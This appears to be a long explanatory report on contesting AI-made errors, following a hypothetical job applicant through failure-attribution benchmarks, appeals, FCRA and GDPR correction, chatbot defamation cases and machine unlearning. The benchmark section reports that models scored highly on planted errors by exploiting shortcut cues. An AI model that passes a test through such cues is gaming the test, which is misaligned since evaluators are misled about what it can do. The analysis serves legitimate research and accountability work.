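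| Test (all failures arose naturally) | Best agent accuracy | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, rerun by Luo and colleagues | 70% | 47% |
| LongRCA, rerun by Luo and colleagues | 54% | 24% |
| TraceElephant, with full logs and reruns | 67% | 33% |

### Why some scores are above 90%

Some reported figures are much higher, and a vendor selling an attribution tool might well quote them. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% accuracy in finding the exact step on the Who&When Pro benchmark, but the same method gets 27% on TraceElephant.

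The difference lies mainly in where the failures come from. The 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro* were created deliberately, by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only cases in which this turned success into failure. Each label therefore rests on something close to a replay with one change, which makes it more trustworthy than an expert's opinion after the fact.

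But planted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step alone, so it couldn't notice when one step contradicted another. It still found the planted error in 95–100% of cases in the two systems that recorded the agents' reasoning. In one of the systems, the injection process had also left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Language models that the researchers trained on these labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

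RecordRoute also relies on word and character counts, so its 91% may partly reflect cues of this kind. A test by Duan and colleagues on agent software that was not in its training data also suggests this. RecordRoute found the right step in 49% of cases overall, the same as a rule that always blamed the last step.

Scoring rules can mislead too. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in the conversation did about as well as GPT-4.1 on a common measure that gives partial credit. When only exactly correct answers counted, GPT-4.1 scored 21% and blaming everyone scored 1.5%.

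### Experts also disagree

Finding the step that caused a failure is difficult partly because researchers define that step differently. Suppose Vendor A's system misread the document, and a second program at Vendor A, whose job was to compare dismissals with their sources, let the line through. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the misreading, because it came first. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake and it didn't, so under their definition the decisive failure is the missed check. If the contract had made the employer responsible for checking profiles, the employer would be to blame under the same definition. A tool trained on these labels would rely on an assumption about responsibility that a court might not share.

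Even with an agreed definition, the experts who labelled TraceElephant often differed before they discussed the difficult cases. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows for more than one defensible answer.

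### Are the results good enough for evidence?

They are not good enough to prove which company was at fault. The 70% figure is an average over puzzles and web-research tasks with known answers, so it is weak evidence that the tool would be right about Rosa, even though it exceeds the "more likely than not" standard in many civil claims. The tests give the tool the complete log of a single system, whereas Rosa's records come from three companies with reasons to leave things out. Testers also tell the tool that the run failed, but nothing in Rosa's log looks like a failure, since every system did what its operator expected and produced a plausible rejection.

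The tools are more useful for deciding where to look. On another set of natural failures, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37% of the time, but the faulty step was among its top three 78% of the time. A person can read three steps, compare each with its source and rule out the ones that aren't at fault. The evidence would then be the contradiction between the faulty step and its source, which a court can see for itself, so it wouldn't matter how the tool found it.

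*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses a more principled statistical method, conformal prediction, to produce such shortlists. The method returns a set of candidates large enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90%, provided that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate it. A long list is a useful warning that the tool can't narrow down the answer. But the 90% is an average over many cases and doesn't apply to Rosa's in particular.

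The approach closest to her problem is BLADE, which examines the handoffs between steps. In one of its examples, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are furthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. BLADE uses a model to judge whether each step used its source faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Guo and colleagues found that these checks improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while only mapping which step relied on which gave mixed results. The gain is modest, but these are the right checks for a misread document.

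An investigator can then test any suspect these tools identify. *Dittany* (2026) mentions a system called DoVer that does this automatically by intervening at the suspected point and running the task again.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends largely on what the companies have kept and will let a reviewer use:

| What the reviewer has | What to do | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vendors' explanations | Combine them, and distrust the details if the chain is long | Which factor to ask about next |
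| The source text and the profile | Read them side by side | Whether the profile is false, but not whether that changed the outcome |
| The exact profile, and Vendor B's system in its original version | Replay with repeated runs | Whether the false sentence changed the outcome, and how often |
| The exact profile, and a newer version of the system | Check that the unchanged profile still fails, then replay | Weaker evidence about the original decision |
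| Long logs with inputs, and no suspect | Use automated attribution, then read the steps it names | A shortlist, which may be wrong |
| Logs of outputs only | Ask for the inputs before trying anything else | Very little |

More access doesn't always help an AI judge work out what went wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared AI judges on failed software-engineering tasks, giving them the text of the log, read-only access to the files, or an environment in which they could run code. The best judge could run code, and it agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another, but the benefit of this access varied by model. Weaker judges tended to blame the task when the agent was at fault.

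Rosa's reviewer probably doesn't need an automated judge, because only two AI systems handled her case and Rosa can name the suspect sentence herself. The reviewer can check that sentence against the source text, then ask Vendor B for 40 runs. If Vendor B refuses or no longer has the model, Rosa can still show that the profile was false, but she will have to use the size of the gap between 54 and 60 to argue that the error mattered.

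## Getting the decision reviewed

Only the employer can reverse Rosa's rejection, so she has to object to the employer first, even though Vendor A made the mistake. Correcting her profile in Vendor A's files would not reopen her application. How long she has to object, and whether anyone holds the job open while she waits, depends on where she lives and what kind of decision she is contesting.

### Deadlines, proof and the meantime

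The table compares Rosa's options with those of people whom a US health insurer or public agency has refused. Individuals can buy health plans under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Medicare covers older and disabled people, more than half of them through Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers. Medicaid covers people on low incomes.

| Route | Time limits | Who must prove what | Does the decision stand meanwhile? |
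|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's own complaints procedure | Whatever the employer sets | In practice, Rosa must show the error | Yes |
| Human intervention under GDPR Article 22(3) | None for asking; the employer has one month to respond, or three in complex cases | The employer must be able to show that it complied with the GDPR | Yes |
| Complaint to an EU data protection authority | None in the GDPR; the authority must report on progress within three months | The same, once the authority investigates | Yes, unless the authority orders otherwise |
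| Appeal against an ACA plan | 180 days to appeal to the insurer, then four months to seek outside review | Usually the patient, that the plan covers the treatment | Yes, but the insurer must keep covering treatment already under way during the internal appeal |
| Appeal against a Medicare Advantage refusal | 65 days from the notice | Usually the patient, as above | Yes |
| Appeal when a Medicare Advantage insurer ends nursing-home coverage | Noon on the day before coverage ends | The insurer, that ending coverage is right | Coverage runs to the date in the notice |
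| Medicaid hearing | Up to 90 days, depending on the state | Usually the state for a cut, and the applicant for a new claim | No, if the recipient asks before the cut takes effect |

None of Rosa's routes keeps the job open. An employer that takes the full month to answer will probably have hired someone else by then. The closest thing to a suspension is the waiting period that the FCRA requires before a rejection, if the FCRA applies to her case. In the EU, she can also tell the employer to stop using the disputed data while it checks them, but this doesn't undo a rejection already made.

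The GDPR is also vague about what the employer must do once she asks. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that it gives people a right to contest automated decisions but doesn't set an exact procedure. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person sends.

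### Due process in public decisions

Medicaid recipients can keep their benefits during an appeal because the US Constitution guarantees due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. Private employers have no such obligation.

Due process also affects what people can argue at the hearing. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* sets out recommendations from a 2024 workshop of officials, technologists and advocates, including a woman with severe disabilities who described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments of need. One recommendation is that claimants must be able to raise relevant facts the software never considered. If the legal test is "medical necessity", the factors in the software can't be the only way to meet it. Another is that contractors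 should not be able to use trade secrecy to block a challenge, which matters when an agency has bought its system from one company and its data from another.

A right of appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. The paper also distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right, so a resident who isn't notified has no claim under it.

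### Two reviews of Rosa's case

Suppose Rosa writes to the employer that nobody has ever dismissed her for misconduct, and asks for a person to look at her application again. (Both versions of what follows are invented.)

In the first version, a recruiter opens the profile and the score. The profile describes a dismissal for misconduct, and 54 seems about right to the recruiter for someone with that history. The recruiter types "Reviewed manually, score consistent with profile, rejection upheld" and closes the file after four minutes, so the employer can now truthfully claim that a human reviewed the case.

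Dignum and colleagues model contesting a decision as a dialogue in which the company makes a claim and, whenever the person disputes it, must support it with another claim or lose the point. The employer rejected Rosa because she scored below 60. It believes she scored below 60 because she had been dismissed, and it believes she had been dismissed because that is in her profile. The recruiter reviewing the decision stopped there and treated the profile as fact, although Rosa had disputed exactly that. One more step would have taken the recruiter to the source text, which doesn't support the employer's argument.

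In the second version, the reviewer takes that step and keeps a record:

| Step | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Read the source text before the profile and score | "The applicant reported misconduct by two colleagues" |
| Check each statement that Rosa disputes | "The profile states that she was dismissed. The source contradicts this" |
| Set the old score aside and ask Vendor B to score a corrected profile | "New score 61" |
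| Decide | "Rejection withdrawn, applicant invited to interview" |
| Send Rosa the reasons and tell Vendor A about the error | Date, reviewer's name and copies of both texts |

The reviewer also needs authority to override the score. If the corrected profile had scored 58, a reviewer bound by the cut-off would have had to reject Rosa again. A reviewer with that authority could ask whether Vendor B's system marks people down for reporting misconduct, and invite her anyway.

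If no copy of the source text survives, nobody can support the disputed statement, so the fairest course is probably to leave it out and assess the rest of the application.

Beyond Rosa's case, a regulator can use the record of reasons to see whether reviewers ever open the source. If an employer's reviewers have upheld all of the last thousand rejections, either the system is remarkably good or the reviewers are approving whatever it produces.

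### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Experiments suggest that people often go along with a machine even when they can check it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 online participants to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants followed severely biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases. The professional recruiters in the experiment that Buijsman cites made less effort when the system was more accurate.

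The people in both experiments were making first decisions, whereas someone who reviews a complaint has heard that something may be wrong and might look harder. But the radiologists deferred even with the X-ray in front of them, and Rosa's first reviewer had only the profile. Having reviewers read the source before they see the score seems an easy precaution, although neither experiment tested it.

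### Notes, codes and claims in health care

Health care has a real chain much like Rosa's. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, describes how an AI "scribe" records a patient's conversation with a clinician and drafts a summary for the clinician to check. Coding software uses the summary and other records to suggest billing codes for the insurance claim. Human coders usually review these, but newer products can assign codes on their own. The claim then goes to an insurer, which may use its own software to decide what to pay.

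There is decent evidence that the first step goes wrong fairly often. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at one Californian health system check 356 notes drafted by an AI scribe in 2024. Of these notes, 18% left out something relevant, 11.5% included something invented, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One note wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another omitted a discussion of home safety and assisted living. In a larger set of 960 notes, physicians had left 15% unedited. That doesn't prove carelessness, because about two-thirds of the notes they checked had no faults. The physicians were volunteers judging their own patients' notes, and scribes may have improved since.

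Suppose an insurer refused a nursing-home stay because the record contained nothing about the patient being unsafe at home. Anyone who reviewed only the note would agree with the refusal. The recording would settle the matter, but GAO warns that some scribes don't store recordings or transcripts. The patient does have one advantage over Rosa, because the physician was in the room and can correct the note and support the appeal.

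The later steps are more contentious. Insurers and health care providers agree, according to Axios, that "coding intensity" (billing for more complex care) has risen as scribes have spread, but they disagree about the cause. Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* reports a study of six health systems that found the same association, and its summary suggests that more accurate notes might explain it. Some insurers have responded by paying less. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a trade article, reports that since October 2025 Cigna has automatically lowered many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher one. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) alleges that insurers' automated rules often cut payments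 without a review of the medical records. Hospitals lose money from these cuts, so their association is not a neutral source.

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient should need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it to deny care in place of physicians. UnitedHealth disputes that the program makes coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on whether it does. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the surviving claims are contract claims. UnitedHealth had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the central question is whether it broke a promise of human judgement.

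The order refers to a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that the program caused the increase. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) cites press reports that internal documents set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the reports are accurate, employees had little authority to depart from the program's predictions. Potter is a long-standing critic of the industry, and UnitedHealth may give a different account at trial.

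The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's design and UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, but not the program's data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, and under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Potter describes similar suits against Humana, over the same program, and against Cigna, whose doctors allegedly denied claims in batches at about one per second.

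Neither the lawsuits nor the official reports trace a refusal to a false sentence in an AI-written note. Each step in the health care chain exists, but the complete sequence is a plausible risk that has not yet been documented.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

People appeal very few denied health insurance claims. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports about 85 million denied in-network claims and 263,000 appeals, a rate of roughly 0.3%. Insurers upheld their decision in 66% of appeals (63% according to the printed counts), so about a third succeeded. Patients took only 4% of the upheld denials to an outside reviewer, and many may not have known they could. In a 2023 survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to outside review, and 51% were unsure about their appeal rights.

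Medicare Advantage looks very different:

| Data | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ACA plans on HealthCare.gov, 2024 | 0.3% | About a third |
| Medicare Advantage, all requests for advance approval, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-home admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

The second row comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and its success rate includes partial reversals. The third comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report on 19 insurers by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-home requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's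 denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Nursing homes are an extreme case, since a companion report summarised by the American Hospital Association found that only 36% of appeals over long-term care hospitals and 43% of those over inpatient rehabilitation succeeded.

Another comparison is the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives users of online platforms six months to complain about a decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The platform can't leave the complaint to automated systems alone. According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million such decisions in roughly the first two years, and platforms reversed nearly 30% of them. Users can also go to certified outside bodies, whose rulings don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies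 dealt with only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed.

### The people who never appeal

It is tempting to conclude that about 81% of Medicare Advantage denials are wrong. But the 81% covers only the denials that someone appealed. Let *p* be the share of the other denials that insurers would also reverse if anyone asked. The share of all denials that would not survive an appeal is then

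0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *p*

The answer ranges from about 9% if *p* is 0 to about 98% if *p* is 1, and the published figures are compatible with any value in between. About 3.6 million denials a year are not appealed.

People with strong cases are probably somewhat more likely to appeal, which would lower *p*, but other things also affect who appeals, such as how ill the patient is and whether a relative or physician has time to help. If the strength of the case were the main factor, we would expect ACA patients, who appeal least, to win most often, but they win least often. However, the two sets of figures measure different things, since the ACA data cover bills after treatment and the Medicare data cover requests before it.

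KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using standard advance requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in ACA plans. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three where a denial goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds it, and the inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review appeals closely the first time. So a success rate partly measures how seriously the reviewer takes appeals. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, since KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a necessary document.

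The "90% error rate" that people often attribute to nH Predict has the same flaw. Potter explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. To estimate the real rate, a regulator could have independent clinicians review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, checking them against the original records. An employer could do the same with rejected applicants, and would find some of the people in Rosa's position who never wrote in.

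### Appeals that AI writes

A language model can draft an appeal in a minute or two from a denial letter and a copy of the policy. It can also tell people they have a right to appeal, which the survey suggests many don't know. KFF expects AI tools to help patients and providers with appeals, though it warns that protecting consumers may be difficult.

The tool can use only the information the person has. Without the profile, it would write Rosa an eloquent appeal about her plentiful experience, and the false dismissal would go unchallenged. It might also invent a fact or a policy clause, and a reviewer who noticed would trust the rest of her letter less.

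Insurers offering ACA plans could probably handle many more appeals. The usual objection to making it easier to appeal is that reviewers would be flooded and good cases would wait behind bad ones. But if appeals rose tenfold, to 2.6 million a year, and each took half an hour, the work would total 1.3 million hours. That would require about 730 full-time reviewers across 157 insurers, or fewer than five each on average. Complicated medical cases would take longer, but insurers that deny 85 million claims can reasonably expect some appeals.

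The objection is much stronger in hiring. An employer with 10,000 applicants for one job can't carefully review 9,999 rejections, and every rejected applicant could appeal for free. The employer could limit full reviews to people who say a specific statement is false, which is quick to check against a source, but that would be fair only if it had shown them the profile first. If the employer used AI to answer the appeals instead, one system would again be reading another's text, and a false sentence could get through for the same reason as before.

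### What people want from a review

Formal appeal rights are designed for a person who writes a letter on her own. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a hypothetical system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The study found that contesting a decision depended heavily on cooperation with others, including officials and third parties, and identified support from other people as a separate theme. An adviser who knows to ask for the source text might help Rosa more than another month to appeal.

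Evidence is mixed on whether human oversight makes decisions seem fairer. One of Yurrita Semperena's experiments found no clear effect. A later study found a positive effect, and people's views also depended on who made the decision, the type of model and where the data came from. She concludes that human intervention should mean more than having a person make the final decision. An employee at Vendor A who compared every alleged dismissal with its source would have helped Rosa more than a recruiter who confirmed the score. These studies measured perceived fairness, however, and people can feel fairly treated by a review that gets the facts wrong.

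## Correcting the false record and its copies

Suppose the employer withdraws the rejection and interviews Rosa. Vendor A's profile still describes her as dismissed for misconduct, and the next employer to buy her profile will read the same description. In Hopkins and colleagues' typology, she has had recourse but not repair. They expect repair to be difficult in AI supply chains, which lack the modularity and redundancy that make faults easy to isolate and correct.

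### Disputing an item with a reporting agency

Congress created a procedure for correcting files about people in 1970, as part of the FCRA. If Vendor A counts as a reporting agency, which the courts have not decided, the statute, as printed in govinfo's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, would work like this:

1. Rosa tells Vendor A that the sentence is wrong. Vendor A must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. It can take up to 15 days more if she sends relevant information in the meantime.
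2. Within five business days of her complaint, Vendor A notifies whoever supplied the item (the *furnisher*) and passes on all the relevant information she sent.
3. Vendor A deletes or corrects the item if it is inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it.
4. Within five business days of finishing, Vendor A sends her the result and a revised report.
5. If she asks, Vendor A also notifies employers that received the item in the past two years, and other recipients from the past six months. She has to name them.

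The rule on unverifiable items is very valuable to Rosa because she would struggle to prove that something never happened. If nobody can confirm the dismissal, Vendor A must remove it. But Vendor A can end a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, for example because she gave too little information. She should therefore quote the exact sentence she disputes and attach whatever evidence she has. If Vendor A keeps the sentence, she can add a short statement to her file, and later reports must note that she disputes the item.

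A deleted item can return only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must tell the consumer within five business days of restoring it.

### How well disputes work

A classic Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study, completed in 2012, had 1,001 people go through their credit reports with a trained helper. About 26% found an error that could affect their credit, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. For 5% of participants, the change was large enough that they might have got cheaper loans. In 2015 the FTC went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and about 70% still believed that at least one item was wrong. Most people have no helper, so these results probably overstate how well the dispute procedure works for them.

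Later findings are worse. The FCRA requires the CFPB to forward complaints from people who appear to have already disputed an item to the three national credit bureaus. In January 2022 the CFPB reported that the bureaus had given relief in less than 2% of these cases in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus suspected that credit-repair firms had submitted many of the complaints and often didn't respond to the substance, so the fall reflects how they handled complaints more than how accurate the files were. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million after finding that it had ignored documents people sent in and let deleted errors back into their reports.

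All of this concerns credit files, where a bank can look up whether someone missed a payment. An AI-written profile is harder to check.

### When no person made the statement

Rosa's former employer supplied an accurate document, but Vendor A's system misread it. If Vendor A asks the employer whether the document is accurate, the employer will say yes, and Vendor A may record its system's false sentence as verified. Vendor A has to ask whether the employer dismissed Rosa for misconduct. For AI-written statements, the dispute procedure should therefore require the agency to send the furnisher the disputed sentence and the passage it came from.

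If the model invented the sentence, there is no furnisher. Vendor A can't verify the item, so it seems fairly clear that the FCRA requires Vendor A to delete it. Asking the model again would be weak verification, because it might repeat its mistake.

Deletion may not last, either. Vendor A might write a new profile for each application from the same documents. If its system produces the false dismissal 30% of the time, as in the hypothetical rerun of 20 profiles, the chance that it appears in at least one of Rosa's next five profiles is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The FCRA requires "reasonable procedures" to prevent deleted information from reappearing. Vendor A would need to store the correction separately and check every new profile of Rosa against it. Deleted errors can also return when a database updates itself from outside sources. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit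 Reporting Act* against Eightfold quotes the company describing its talent data as "self-refreshing".

The FCRA already has a rule for one kind of chain. A reseller, which merges information from other agencies' files, has five business days to work out whether it caused an error. If it did not, it must pass the dispute to the agency that supplied the information. Vendor B probably isn't a reseller, because it produces its own scores, but a similar duty would get Rosa's complaint to Vendor A even if she had never heard of Vendor A.

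### Correction under the GDPR

In the EU, Rosa has to show only that Vendor A is a controller. CNPD's *CHAPTER III*, the Luxembourg data protection authority's copy of the text, contains the three main articles:

- *Article 16* lets her have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. She can also have incomplete data completed, for example with a statement of her own.
- *Article 17* lets her have data erased on certain grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs them or processed them unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.
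- *Article 19* requires the controller to tell every recipient about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Rosa asks, it must also tell her who they are.

Article 19 has the same wording in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). It is better for Rosa than the American rule on past recipients, because she doesn't have to name anyone and there is no two-year limit. But the FCRA is more explicit about unverifiable items and about errors that come back.

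Rosa should usually ask for correction rather than erasure, because if Vendor A erases the old profile, she loses her best evidence for a compensation claim. Under Article 18, she can have a controller keep data it no longer needs, without otherwise using them, if she needs them for a legal claim. Vendor A could correct the working profile and keep the old version in restricted storage.

It is less clear whether Rosa can have the score of 54 corrected. Vendor B could argue that the score accurately records what its system produced from the profile it received. Rosa would reply that the employer treats the score as an assessment of her, and that this assessment is wrong. She seems to have the better argument, but neither Article 16 nor Article 19 expressly requires a company that receives a correction to run its system again.

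### Complaints about chatbots

Companies that run chatbots have often responded to correction requests by hiding the false statement. In 2023 the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to UODO, the Polish data protection authority, that ChatGPT had generated falsehoods about him. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ChatGPT faces complaint for alleged privacy violations*, OpenAI first blocked prompts that mentioned him, which he had not asked for, and then told him it could not correct the errors. He suggested a filter that would check ChatGPT's answers against a database of corrections. UODO also said that OpenAI had not fulfilled his request. Blocking could hurt Rosa, who might lose the next job too if a recruiter's system refused to process her name.

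noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), from a privacy campaign group, describes a worse falsehood. ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children, and mixed in true details such as his home town. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT web search, and it stopped repeating the story. When a reporter asked the same question for Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, the answer was neutral. One question is weak evidence that the story would never come back.

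Regulators have settled very little. Norway's authority passed Holmen's complaint to Ireland's, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. An earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, also went to Ireland's authority. The timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* ends in January 2025, when a complaint-handling unit took on that earlier complaint.

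Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the violations listed in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) concern matters such as transparency and age checks, not false statements. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining whether OpenAI had complied, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

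It is also unsettled whether the GDPR covers every invented statement about an identifiable person. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A line in a hiring profile is plainly meant as fact, so by this test the GDPR should cover the one about Rosa.

### What courts have ordered

Courts have moved faster. In September 2025 a Hamburg court prohibited xAI from spreading a false statement that its chatbot Grok had made about a German association, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports. A case in Munich shows in more detail what happens after a complaint. Two publishers said that in January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked them to subscription scams by mixing in information about unrelated companies. The judgment, LG München I (2026), gives the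 sequence:

- On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google. It replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form.
- On 10 February, according to the publishers, a new search produced a text that was similar in the main points.
- On 24 February Google asked for more information.
- On 28 May the court prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

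Google argued that there was no risk of repetition because a machine-learning update had already removed the text. The court issued the injunction anyway. One of its reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, was that victims would otherwise have no remedy for claims that appear in no source.

According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, the ruling also means that a provider that receives a complaint may have to check whether the sources support the disputed text, even if the violation isn't obvious. But Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), and days later a Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries in a trademark and unfair competition case.

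In the United States, James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that the false statements began by May 2025 and continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them. He has not proved his allegations, but part of his suit is going ahead. In July 2026, Google also failed to end a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

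### Where the sentence can survive

Correcting the profile doesn't correct the copies, and each kind of copy needs different treatment.

| Location | Possible correction | Who can make it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page or profile | Replace the sentence and add a dated correction | The website, or Vendor A | Open the page, or request a new copy of the profile |
| Cache (a temporary copy kept for speed) | Clear it, or wait for it to expire | Whoever runs the cache | Fetch the text by the same route as the downstream system |
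| Search index | Index the corrected page, or remove the result | The search company, or the vendor for its own index | Search for her name together with the false claim |
| Agent memory (notes an AI agent keeps between tasks) | Delete or replace the note | The operator, and sometimes the user | Inspect the notes, then ask again in a new session |
| Summaries and scores based on it | Rewrite or recalculate them | Each company that holds one | Check which version of the profile each one used |
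| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Filter the output, edit the model or retrain it | The model's developer | Ask in many different ways, with web search off |

It is better to correct the source first, then work downstream, and run all the tests again some weeks later. If an operator clears an agent's memory while the original page is still wrong, the agent may read the page again and store the same claim.

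A vendor's own search index is easy to overlook. Many AI systems split documents into passages and store each one as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, usually with a copy of the text. Deleting the document doesn't necessarily delete these entries. The EU's Court of Justice held in *TU and RE v Google* (2022) that a person can have a result removed from a public search engine by showing that the information is manifestly inaccurate, without first winning a case against the website.

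Summaries are the hardest copies to find, because their wording differs from the original. A recruiter's system might have shortened the profile to "left her last job after a disciplinary matter", and a search for "misconduct" or "dismissed" would miss it.

Marking a statement as withdrawn is often better than deleting it, because a system that holds an old copy can then compare it with the withdrawal notice. But a correction that reads "Rosa was not dismissed for misconduct" contains the same words that Vendor A's system got wrong, and another model might misread it. A separate field, such as "dismissed for misconduct: no", would make an error less likely.

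### Removing a fact from a trained model

The false line about Rosa may never get into a model's weights, since a model doesn't normally learn from each request it answers. It could get in if a company trained a model on old profiles, or if the claim reached the web and a developer collected it there. noyb argues that people can't be certain an error is gone unless the developer retrains the whole model, which is extremely expensive for a large one.

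Researchers have looked for ways to remove specific data from a trained model with less computation than retraining it from scratch, which is known as *machine unlearning*. In *TOFU* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained models on biographies of 200 invented authors, tried to remove some of the biographies from the models, and compared the results with models trained without them. None of the methods they tested worked well.

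Other experiments suggest that unlearning often hides facts instead of removing them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on unrelated facts that had also been unlearned. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely can also undo unlearning. In their tests, compression raised the average share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that models retained from 21% to 83%.

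These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer methods may do better. Hiding a false claim may be enough when one company runs the model and controls every answer, but it is a much weaker fix for a model that anyone can download, compress and retrain.

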